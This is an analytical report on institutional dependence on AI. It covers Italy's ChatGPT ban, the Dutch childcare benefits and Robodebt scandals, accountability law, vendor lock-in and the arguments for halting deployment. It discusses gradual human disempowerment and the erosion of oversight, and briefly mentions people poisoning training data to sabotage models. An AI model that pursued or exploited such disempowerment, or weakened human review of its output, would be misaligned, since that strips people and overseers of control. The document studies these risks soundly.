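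Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT came somewhat closer to removing a system without a substitute, though a few rival chatbots remained available. At the end of March, the country's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because it saw no legal basis for using the data to train models. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check.

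In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured how Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT affected programmers' output. They compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of the recovery may have come from people who regained access to ChatGPT.

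Their later analysis makes the first result look less certain. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The beginners may have improved because they had been losing time to the model's poor suggestions. ChatGPT was also only four months old when the ban began, so hardly any employer could already have cut staff or changed deadlines because of the tool.

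Service outages provide a similar test on a smaller scale, since nobody chooses when they happen. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading in American shares fell while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. Some investors evidently relied on it to interpret that news. But an investor who expects the service back within hours can postpone a trade, which is much less disruptive than having to decide without help for a year.

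A general halt would differ from all these cases, making stopping harder in some ways and easier in others. It would remove the substitutes that made the civilian agencies' switch easy, and a government office could not lawfully get round it as Italian programmers did. Rival firms would have to stop at the same time, so each would lose less by stopping, but the halt would not bind foreign armies.

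The expected length of a halt would also affect how institutions prepared for it. Staff who expected the ban on Claude to end soon kept building on the model, and some contractors planned for its return. An agency facing a six-month halt might likewise let cases pile up, whereas one facing a halt of several years would have to hire and train people. The short halt would look cheaper partly because the agency had not rebuilt its ability to decide without AI.

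## Who is responsible and who is in control when AI shapes decisions?

An institution that uses an AI system to help make decisions is still responsible for them, and someone must be able to correct them. Holding the institution responsible and correcting its decisions are both harder when a company builds the system, an agency configures it, and an official sees only its output. Someone who receives a wrong decision may find that nobody can explain it, and several institutions may make the same mistake because they bought the same product.

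### Blame without a culprit, and the wrong culprit

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have done otherwise. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can cause harm for which no one meets these conditions, which he called a responsibility gap. Nobody writes the rules that such a machine ends up following, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict what it will do.

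Suppose the benefits agency's fraud score led an investigator to refuse an honest claimant. The engineer who trained the model controlled how it worked but had never heard of the claimant. The investigator knew the claimant's file but couldn't see why the score was high. The manager who bought the model knew little about the model or the claimant. All three contributed to the refusal, but none had both the knowledge and the control that blame normally requires.

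Organisations usually find someone to blame for a harm, though, and when an automated system fails, it is often the nearest human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because blaming that person protects the technology and the people who chose it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The agency can discipline the investigator because he signed the refusal, even if his manager gave him one minute per file and the experiments on human oversight suggest that he was unlikely to notice the error.

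### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority runs a benefit that covers part of many parents' childcare costs. Until 2019 it wrongly accused tens of thousands of these parents of fraud. From 2013 a risk model helped it choose whom to check. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) fined the finance minister, describes this model as a self-learning algorithm that used dozens of indicators to estimate whether an application contained errors. Applications it rated as risky went to staff for a manual check.

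From March 2016 to October 2018, one indicator in the tax authority's model was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Combined with other indicators, a foreign nationality raised the chance of a check. The tax authority had included the indicator because of its inspectors' past findings. If those inspectors had scrutinized foreigners more closely, the model would have reproduced that pattern. The minister later conceded that the indicator had no proper justification.

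Most of the harm to parents came after the model had selected them. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority suspended their benefits and asked for more evidence, but often refused to tell them what was missing. A missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own share could lead to a demand for large sums, payable at once. In a hypothetical case, a family that had received €30,000 over three years and paid €300 of its own share late might have had to repay all of the benefits. That sum resulted from harsh rules and officials' rigid reading of them, not from the risk model. The authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its anti-fraud work, so it had a reason to keep claiming money even when the accusation was weak.

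Knowledge and control were divided roughly as Matthias described. Officials who used the scores could not see which facts had produced them, and the model adjusted itself without anyone programming each change. But the law left no gap in responsibility, because the data-protection authority held the finance minister responsible for the unlawful processing of nationality data. The minister accepted its findings, and it fined him €2.75 million. The news agency AP (2022) reported that the authority later added a record fine of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of 270,000 people whom the tax office suspected of fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

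The model was only partly to blame for the scandal. The mistreatment began years before 2013, and a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 blamed all branches of the state more than any software. The inquiry called them "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights", as quoted in Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

### Paying for the mistakes

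Compensation has taken longer than planned. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). Parents receive damages equal to 25% of the amount they lost and €500 for each half-year their problems lasted, with a minimum payment of €30,000. The average award was about €40,400. By the end of 2025, the state had paid more than €1.7 billion in this main compensation, according to the ministry's answers to the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

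That is a fraction of the full cost. The government has budgeted about €11.3 billion for 2020 to 2028, or about €258,000 per recognised parent. The money also covers debts, further damages, and payments to children and former partners. At the end of 2025 the redress organisation employed the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff. In September 2026 the responsible minister warned that the work might still miss its end-of-2027 target. A foundation that handles most claims for additional damage was settling about 300 a month but needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*.

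The state may also have compensated many people it had not wronged. The newspaper NRC, relying on seven unnamed sources and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) explains that the government had assumed these parents never received a letter warning them that their benefit would stop. A register of the letters existed, but politicians blocked its use, reportedly because they feared being accused again of treating citizens unfairly. Government auditors have since found the register reliable. At the minimum payment, 20,000 mistaken awards would total €600 million. The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file.

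Money can't repair some of the harm. Dutch News reported in 2024 that social workers had removed over 1,600 children from affected families. More recent estimates approach 5,000, and only about 5% have gone home, according to EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing*. A government-appointed commission concluded in 2025 that the scandal played a large part in many of the removals, although the scandal did not cause every one.

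Courts are still working out who the state is answerable to. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children whose mother had already received €197,092. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, the court found that the benefit rules protect only the parent who applies, but that the state should have foreseen the effect on the whole family and taken the children's interests into account. The judges called the case exceptional, so other children cannot simply rely on it.

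### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did comparable damage with simple arithmetic. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, some dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA. The department took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year, although benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight.

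A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing. Averaging her yearly income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 each, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight when she received benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, the calculation shows an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in all. She owes nothing, but to prove it she may need payslips from an employer she left five years ago.

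Counts of the people affected by the Robodebt scheme vary, partly because they measure different things. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government wrongly collected over A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims. Mothers told the commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

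The Federal Court ruled the Robodebt scheme unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts. It also reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, according to the summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and recommended in a sealed chapter that authorities consider civil or criminal action against several people, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

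Matthias's argument explains little about Robodebt. Officials could see exactly how the calculation worked, public servants and lawyers warned them that it was wrong, and ministers could have stopped it. The government continued the scheme for about three years after heavy public criticism began.

Both scandals involved technology much simpler than today's language models. Robodebt calculated debts by averaging income. The Dutch model learned from data, but it only selected applications for checking. An agency can still come to depend on such tools. If it raises debts by averaging and has no staff to collect payslips, it cannot simply go back to checking individual incomes.

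### Responsibility by design

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that AI need not create responsibility gaps. They attribute "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility is lost, to decisions about how to build the technology and organise the office around it. If an agency buys a model without records of its outputs, or gives nobody the authority to correct it, its leaders can be held responsible for that choice.

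Their argument draws on an older account of public service. Officials accept limits on their discretion, and in return they bear little personal blame for decisions that follow the rules. Responsibility passes up through the hierarchy to elected politicians. This works because officials care about their jobs, promotions and freedom. An agency cannot demote a model or send it to prison, so it has to make a person who would care about a penalty responsible for each decision. Schmitz and Bryson also require that staff can verify that a system works correctly, and that the system does not weaken the agency's legitimacy or its long-term ability to serve the public.

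This is a good answer to Matthias, because a manager who may not know what a learning system will do in a particular case still knows that it is unpredictable and can decide not to use it where a mistake would ruin someone. The Dutch tax authority would have failed the test on verification, since its officials could not see why the model had picked an applicant.

Robodebt shows that clear lines of responsibility are not enough. Ministers and senior officials were plainly in charge, but they ignored the warnings. Naming a responsible person also recreates the moral crumple zone if that person has no power to change anything. In the earlier example, the investigator with one minute per file could do little about the errors, but his manager could have given him fewer files, so it makes more sense to hold the manager responsible.

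A state can compensate people for the harm its system causes before investigators settle who was to blame, and even if no one was. The Dutch government tried to be generous in this way, and its experience suggests that such compensation still requires good records of what happened to each person.

### What it takes to challenge a decision

A parent whose benefit stops needs to know that an AI system contributed to the decision, and she needs reasons specific enough to dispute. If the notice says "We have no signed contract with your childcare provider for March", she can send the contract, but she can't answer "Your application was high risk". She also needs time, perhaps a lawyer, and an official who can review and change the decision. If the state collects the money it says she owes while she waits, she may lose her home even if she later wins.

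Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

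Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an institution can argue that it doesn't apply when an employee approves each output, however quickly. Two organisations can also split the work so that neither seems to make an automated decision. That was the issue in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it. SCHUFA would not fully explain the score either, and maintained that it only supplied information and that lenders made their own decisions.

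In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The scoring company, which knows how the score works, therefore cannot avoid its duties by arguing that the lender made the decision. In a 2025 case involving another credit-scoring company, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, so a formula alone would not be enough.

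It is less clear how far this applies to government. A bank that refuses nearly every applicant below a certain score draws strongly on the score. The benefits agency's fraud score only selects 300 files, and an investigator then looks at other evidence. The agency can reasonably argue that no automated decision has occurred, provided the claimant keeps receiving money during the investigation. If selection stops the payments, as it did for many Dutch parents, the selection itself may have a significant effect.

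In August 2025 the Dutch data-protection authority asked the tax office for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). The plan arrived on 1 December, the authority's deadline. Seven years after it stopped using nationality in its childcare model, the tax office was still planning how to check whether its other tools were lawful.

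Appeals can correct mistakes, but each one normally corrects a single decision. People have filed 19,903 objections in the Dutch redress operation itself, and 37% of those on which officials formally ruled succeeded at least in part. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members struck down income averaging in many individual cases while the scheme continued. If people had appealed 1% of 400,000 unlawful debts and won every appeal, 396,000 debts would have remained.

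Mackenzie-Gray Scott therefore argues that individual members of the public should not bear the burden of recognising and challenging unlawful systems. Collective action can relieve some of this burden. A successful class action cancels everyone's debt, and a rule requiring an agency to apply an adverse ruling to all similar cases would do so sooner. Individual appeals would still be useful because they provide the first sign that something is wrong.

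### Who controls the system

A public agency that buys an AI service shares control of its decisions with the seller. Contracts can settle most of the details, but the agency has to know what to ask for.

The seller's terms may limit how the agency can use the model, as the Pentagon discovered in its dispute with Anthropic. The seller may also replace the model with a newer version. The benefits agency might, for example, investigate every claim that scores above 80 out of 100, which is 300 of its 10,000 weekly claims. If 450 claims score above 80 after an update, the agency will investigate 50% more people, even though neither its rules nor the claimants' behaviour has changed. If one of them sues, the agency will need the version of the model that scored her claim, and the seller may have the only copy.

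Claim files contain medical histories and family disputes, and the seller's staff may be able to read them or use them to improve the product unless the contract forbids it. The seller can also stop providing the service. Schmitz and Bryson point out that a company might go bankrupt or lose interest in a product that a government depends on, especially if the product earns little. They warn that such a system could be used for blackmail or ransom.

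A seller can benefit from the agency's dependence without threatening anyone. Suppose a rival would charge £1 million a year for an equally good service, but switching would cost the agency £5 million. Moving to the rival would then cost £10 million over a five-year contract, so the current seller can charge almost £2 million a year and still be the cheaper option. If switching cost £1 million, the current seller could charge no more than about £1.2 million a year.

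For the United Kingdom, this is also a foreign policy problem. Mackenzie-Gray Scott lists government partnerships with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Palantir, all American companies, and describes them as exchanges in which Britain attracts investment and its public bodies use the companies' technology. He worries that the US government could use this reliance to coerce Britain. He doesn't identify a British service that has been cut off for this reason, but the concern is reasonable because the British government can enforce a contract against a supplier but has much less influence over a foreign government that orders the supplier to break it.

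A supplier's control can also protect the public, for example when a company refuses to let a police force use its model for mass surveillance. Police who had built their own model would not face that refusal. An agency that runs a model on its own computers can keep the same version for years, and nobody else can switch it off, but it needs staff to maintain and secure the model, and many agencies would struggle to find them. Keeping every kind of control inside the state is therefore expensive and not always desirable. An agency has the strongest case for controlling the version it uses, the records of its decisions and the date the service ends, because it cannot answer for its decisions without control of these.

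### The same mistake everywhere

When many institutions rely on the same model, they may all misjudge the same person, leaving that person with no alternative. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out.

Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. About 650 applicants receive at least one wrongful rejection, but practically all get at least one offer. If all ten employers use the same model and it judges each applicant the same way every time, 900 applicants get ten offers and 100 get none.

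The ten employers make 1,000 wrongful rejections whether they share a model or decide independently. Independent mistakes are spread across many people who can each bear one or two rejections, while a shared model's mistakes all fall on the same 100 people. If nine employers use the model and the tenth decides independently, the tenth will accept 90 of those 100 applicants, so only ten are rejected by all ten employers.

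Real employers' judgements were never fully independent. If most employers distrust gaps in a CV, someone who spent five years caring for a parent may be rejected everywhere even without AI. Employers who use the same model may also give it different instructions and get different answers. The true effect of sharing a model therefore lies between the two extremes and depends on how similar employers' judgements were before.

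The best argument for a shared model is that it may be more accurate. If it wrongly rejects only 5% of good applicants, the ten employers make half as many mistakes. But all ten would reject the same 50 people, whereas practically nobody was shut out by every employer before. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in a 2021 model that firms sharing an algorithm can make worse hires as a group, even when the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. However, if somebody finds a fault in a shared model, its maker can correct it for all ten employers at once.

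The problem takes a different form in public services, where a claimant usually has only one benefits agency and variety used to come from its caseworkers. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's argument that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another. One sticks to the rules, another notices a family in trouble, and a third questions an instruction or alerts the press. Replacing their judgement with one system could remove that protection. Public servants were among those who repeatedly raised concerns about Robodebt, and whistle-blowers did the same in the Netherlands.

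Variety among caseworkers is also unfair, because two families in the same position may get different answers from different officials. A consistent system would treat them alike. An agency might sensibly want consistency in ordinary decisions and a variety of people examining complaints, but it can have both only if it still employs enough people who know the work.

### When the regulator depends on the system too

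Supervisors are supposed to catch what officials and suppliers miss, but they often rely on the same organisations for information. The Dutch data-protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) received a tip about the use of nationality data in April 2017 and published its findings in July 2020, nearly two years after the tax office had removed nationality from its risk model. Amnesty International attributes the failure of oversight partly to the tax office's secrecy and partly to the division of the work among several bodies, none of which had binding powers over human rights. Even the recent review of selection tools began with the tax office's own plan, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) assesses.

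A regulator may also use the technology it supervises. Suppose a lender's AI model wrongly refuses 100 customers, and a regulator uses the same model to review the refusals. The model is likely to approve most of its own mistakes. Experienced human reviewers who caught 70 of the 100 would be more useful, even if they were much slower. A regulator that can no longer afford such reviewers has lost its independent way to check the model's decisions.

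Regulators and courts do sometimes act against institutions they need. The Dutch authority fined its own government twice, and Australia's courts ended a scheme that ministers had defended for years. But a fine has limited force against a ministry, because it moves public money from one part of the state to another. The two Dutch fines totaled €6.45 million, compared with a budget of €11.3 billion for repairing the damage.

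An order to stop using the system is more powerful, but the regulator has to be willing to give it. In the earlier example, an office automated most of its decisions and kept 20 of its 100 caseworkers. If a fault made the system wrongly refuse 200 people a week and the supplier needed ten weeks to repair it, leaving the system on would mean 2,000 wrongful refusals, while switching it off would leave more than 15,000 people waiting for a decision. A regulator might well leave it on, and a supplier that expects this has less reason to hurry. If the office had kept all 100 caseworkers and they had stayed in practice, the regulator could have ordered it to switch the system off immediately.

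## What is the argument for halting deployment?

The office that automated its decisions and kept only 20 of its 100 caseworkers would struggle to switch off a faulty system. Supporters of a halt want governments to act before more institutions end up in that position. Few of them make the whole argument, but the fullest case for a halt rests on five premises:

1. Competition spreads dependence on AI, even among institutions that would rather avoid it.
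2. Past some point, nobody can undo the dependence at an acceptable cost.
3. People cannot verify present AI systems well enough for the decisions those systems shape.
4. The systems' errors compound and weaken people's capacity to correct them.
5. A halt preserves choices and gives people time to learn.

The case for a halt needs most of these conditions to hold at once. Dependence alone doesn't justify one if people can test and repair what they depend on, as engineers can with a power grid. Unreliable software is also tolerable if an office can quickly stop using it. A halt is worth considering where institutions can neither check AI well nor easily do without it. Even then, it is justified only if it leaves them in a better position when it ends.

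### Competition

Companies and armies that give up AI risk losing ground to rivals that keep it. Kulveit and colleagues add that the law favours AI over human workers, because employers must pay people a minimum wage, give them safe conditions and pay taxes on their jobs, while an AI system brings few comparable costs. Governments have a further motive to keep AI, because a well-controlled system doesn't take bribes, build its own power base or object to orders.

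Competition can lead institutions into a dependence on AI that none of them would choose. Suppose ten insurers can each save £3 million by automating claims decisions and no longer training claims staff. Each insurer that does this shrinks the pool of trained people the industry could hire in an emergency, which costs every one of the ten £0.5 million. Automating therefore leaves an insurer £2.5 million better off, whatever the others do. But if all ten automate, each saves £3 million and loses £5 million. A halt that bound all ten would prevent this loss, which no insurer can prevent alone.

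The result depends on the invented costs. If each insurer's decision cost the others only £0.2 million, all ten would end up £1 million better off, and competition would have spread a useful tool. The premise also explains little about benefits offices and other institutions without competitors, where tight budgets and cheap offers probably do more to spread AI.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment explains how dependence might become irreversible for a whole society. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these systems have never been able to run without people. This is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without human work.

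In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies pay workers and produce what those workers want to buy. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want. Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief even if no human held it.

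States have depended on their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, a scholar of state formation, who argued that this dependence made states more inclusive and responsive. A government that needs skilled workers has to pay for schools, and one that needs a motivated army drawn from the whole population has a reason to extend political rights. Dictatorships have faced this pressure too, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

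People could lose this influence while keeping the vote if governments came to depend less on their taxes. A government that raises 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending would lose 40% of its revenue if half the population went on strike and stopped paying, so it would have to negotiate. If AI companies later provided 90% of the revenue, the same protest would cost the government only 5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Such states can be less responsive to ordinary citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the military.

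The comparison is imperfect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, though it earns a great deal from oil. Institutions that people built while the state needed its citizens may therefore outlast that need, at least for a while.

A government also needs people to carry out its orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and police can stand aside while protesters overthrow a government that has mistreated their families. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove this limit on government power by letting governments detect unrest early and suppress it without soldiers or police. Officials also use their discretion to soften harsh laws. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, that discretion could disappear, and citizens might need an AI system just to understand the law.

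The obvious remedies can make matters worse. If wages disappeared and the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would rely on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but lose their say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, leaving them struggling to survive.

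Kulveit and colleagues make a theoretical argument that AI able to do most human work could reduce the state's need for its citizens. They call for ways to measure this process but don't show how far it has gone. A hospital's scheduling model has almost no effect on whether the state needs its citizens. If their argument justifies a halt, the case is clearest for armies, police forces and the higher levels of government.

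### Resistance and reversal

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related danger, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations accumulate and weaken a society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts treat people as onlookers. Jedlička argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. In the past, people often fought back when new machines threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on strike, staged hunger strikes and tried to sabotage models by corrupting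 their training data.

He also expects regions to diverge. The European Union has strict AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, China's government tightly controls deployment, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. These differences are a good reason to doubt that competition will make every country equally dependent, but a weaker reason to doubt that it spreads dependence within an industry or between rival armies. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects AI to create a large group of people whose jobs depend on its expansion and who would therefore have strong reason to oppose its removal.

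Jedlička's critique poses a greater challenge to the premise about irreversibility, because political conflict can overturn arrangements that looked permanent. As a small example, the Pentagon removed Claude after a political dispute rather than a technical failure, though it replaced Claude with other models. But the premise concerns how difficult and harmful it would be to undo dependence, and several of the reversals Jedlička imagines involve riots, revolution or war. A country that could remove AI from its government only through violent conflict would still have the kind of dependence the premise describes.

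He also concedes that early choices can lock a society in, that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee future ones. His argument rests on historical analogies, which he calls heuristic, so he can't use it to estimate how likely a reversal is. It is reasonable to conclude that dependence could become very hard to undo in some countries and sectors, but not that it will become permanent everywhere.

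A moratorium would be a form of the resistance that Jedlička finds missing. Its supporters need to show only that disempowerment is likely enough if nobody intervenes, not that it is inevitable. Jedlička notes that a prediction can defeat itself by prompting people to prevent the predicted outcome.

### Checking the systems

In *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, argues that these models can't follow rules reliably enough for critical work. He reports that OpenAI's o3 struggled to keep to the rules of chess even though it could explain them. He also cites a model's failure at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. He reasons that if a system can't obey the rules of a game, nobody should rely on it to obey rules against harming people or let it run armies or infrastructure. He suggests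 pausing the widespread rollout of generative AI in safety-critical fields until it follows rules much more reliably.

OpenAI has since released far more capable models than o3, so its failures at chess are weak evidence about current systems. But even a model that never breaks a rule in testing raises the question of how much testing is enough. If a system makes a certain mistake with probability p, the chance that it makes none in n independent tests is

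(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system makes a mistake with probability p on each decision, the chance that it makes none in n independent test cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once n reaches about 3/p. Suppose a hospital will accept a fatal mistake in no more than one decision in 100,000. To be 95% confident that a system meets this standard, the hospital needs about 300,000 test cases with known right answers and no fatal mistakes. If it could accept one in 1,000, about 3,000 cases would be enough. The result holds only for cases like those in the test, and an update to the model may require a new test.

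So the premise that people can't verify AI systems well enough is strongest for rare and disastrous mistakes. It is much weaker for the benefits agency's fraud score, which the agency can test by comparing a hundred files the score selects with a hundred its old rule of thumb selects.

One commenter on Marcus's essay replied that people don't follow rules reliably either, yet societies rely on them in critical work by having several people check one another, and could do the same with AI systems. Suppose three models each make the wrong decision 5% of the time, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong in only about 0.7% of cases if the models' mistakes are independent, but in 5%, the same as a single model, if they all make the same mistakes. Models that learned from similar data may well share mistakes, so an institution would have to test how often they fail together.

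The comparison with people is still fair. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 6% of honest claimants and a model wrongly refuses 4%, an agency can't defend the caseworkers by pointing out that the model is imperfect. But another commenter who made the same comparison conceded that people understand human limitations far better than those of language models. Agencies have long dealt with tired, careless and biased caseworkers, and their appeals procedures reflect that experience.

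A third commenter worried more about models that almost never fail, because people will be tempted to give them sensitive work even though nobody can yet reduce the risk of failure to near zero. In research on automation bias, reviewers tend to miss more mistakes when a system is consistently accurate, which supports this concern.

Several readers also pointed out that Marcus's argument doesn't support pausing AI in general. One argued that if models can't follow rules, institutions should keep them out of high-impact uses such as the military while developers work on the problem. Marcus's proposal is close to this, despite the title of his piece, but it doesn't specify which uses are critical. One commenter would count a model that controls a surgical robot as critical, but not a chatbot that answers a doctor's questions, because the doctor still decides. That distinction depends heavily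 on the doctor noticing a bad answer.

### Errors and the people who correct them

An institution can recover from a bad decision if somebody notices it, has the authority to object and can persuade others to change course. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI weakens each of these abilities. They use "institutions" to mean fields such as law, medicine and higher education, with their shared norms and values, rather than particular courts or hospitals. According to Hendrix's summary in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (2026), they think most of the damage occurs when AI works exactly as intended.

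Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI undermines expertise because staff who hand over a task stop practising it and teaching it to their successors. They also argue that AI removes occasions for people to question a rule. If an insurer uses an AI filter to deny coverage for a treatment, the patient may learn only that the bill has gone up, and nobody has to defend the denial. They add that AI isolates people, who turn to a machine instead of a colleague and get less practice at resolving disagreements. They cite a survey of workers who had received "workslop", AI output that creates more work for its recipient. About half thought the colleague who sent it was less creative, capable and reliable than they had before.

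They also argue that institutions need people who will take a risk to challenge a decision. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile attack, which proved to be a false alarm. They say an AI system has nothing at stake and no reason to defy its superiors. The example supports their case less clearly than they suggest. Petrov was working with an unreliable warning system, and the arrangement worked because he was free to doubt it. This is a reason to keep people with real authority in the process, which an institution could do without giving up the AI system.

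An institution might lose its ability to correct an AI system's mistakes without noticing. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 claimants a year and reviewers catch 600 of these mistakes. Each year the system makes 10% fewer mistakes, but the reviewers get out of practice and the share they catch also falls by a tenth. After five years the system makes about 590 mistakes a year and about 380 get past the reviewers, slightly fewer than the 400 at the start, so the manager sees nothing wrong. But the reviewers now catch only 35% of mistakes instead of 60%. If a bad update takes the system back to 1,000 mistakes a year, about 650 will get past them.

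The outcome would be better if the reviewers stayed in practice, which some institutions could arrange. Hartzog and Silbey quote Schmitz and Bryson's opposing view that, with the right safeguards, AI can make a bureaucracy more transparent and even more legitimate, but answer that such safeguards rarely last where people are under pressure to save money or finish quickly. That is plausible, but governments can change these incentives. Robodebt also shows that an institution can ignore its mistakes for years without any advanced AI.

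Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions goes well beyond their evidence. They offer good reasons to expect harm and examples of badly used systems, but they don't compare institutions that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't. The narrower premise, that reliance on AI can weaken the ability to correct its mistakes, has better support. The evidence on automation bias is fairly strong, but the evidence that experienced staff lose their skills is mixed.

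### What a halt could preserve

A halt preserves the most if it comes early. If an office still has all 100 of its caseworkers, a two-year halt keeps them in practice and their procedures and records in use. If the office has already dismissed 80 of them, the same halt creates a backlog until the office can replace them. To justify a halt, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known (its option value) must outweigh the benefits the institution gives up in the meantime.

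People can keep learning about AI during a halt to deployment, because testing can continue. The office could run the system on each of its 100,000 cases a year and compare the results with its caseworkers' decisions, without affecting any claimant. But this wouldn't show how caseworkers behave when they see the system's advice, or whether claimants learn to word their applications to suit it. The best evidence on such questions comes from trials in real use, like the Wisconsin bail trial. A strict halt would forbid those trials, so a halt meant to help people learn about AI would need to exempt them.

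Kulveit and colleagues, whose work provides much of the case for acting early, don't propose a general halt to deployment and are cautious about what restrictions can achieve. They want researchers to track human influence, for instance by measuring AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They suggest governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may do or own, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise human work.

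They expect such restrictions to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a restriction costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries accept the cost, the strongest economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. This objection also applies to a moratorium, and more strongly to one on military AI than to one on AI in benefits offices.

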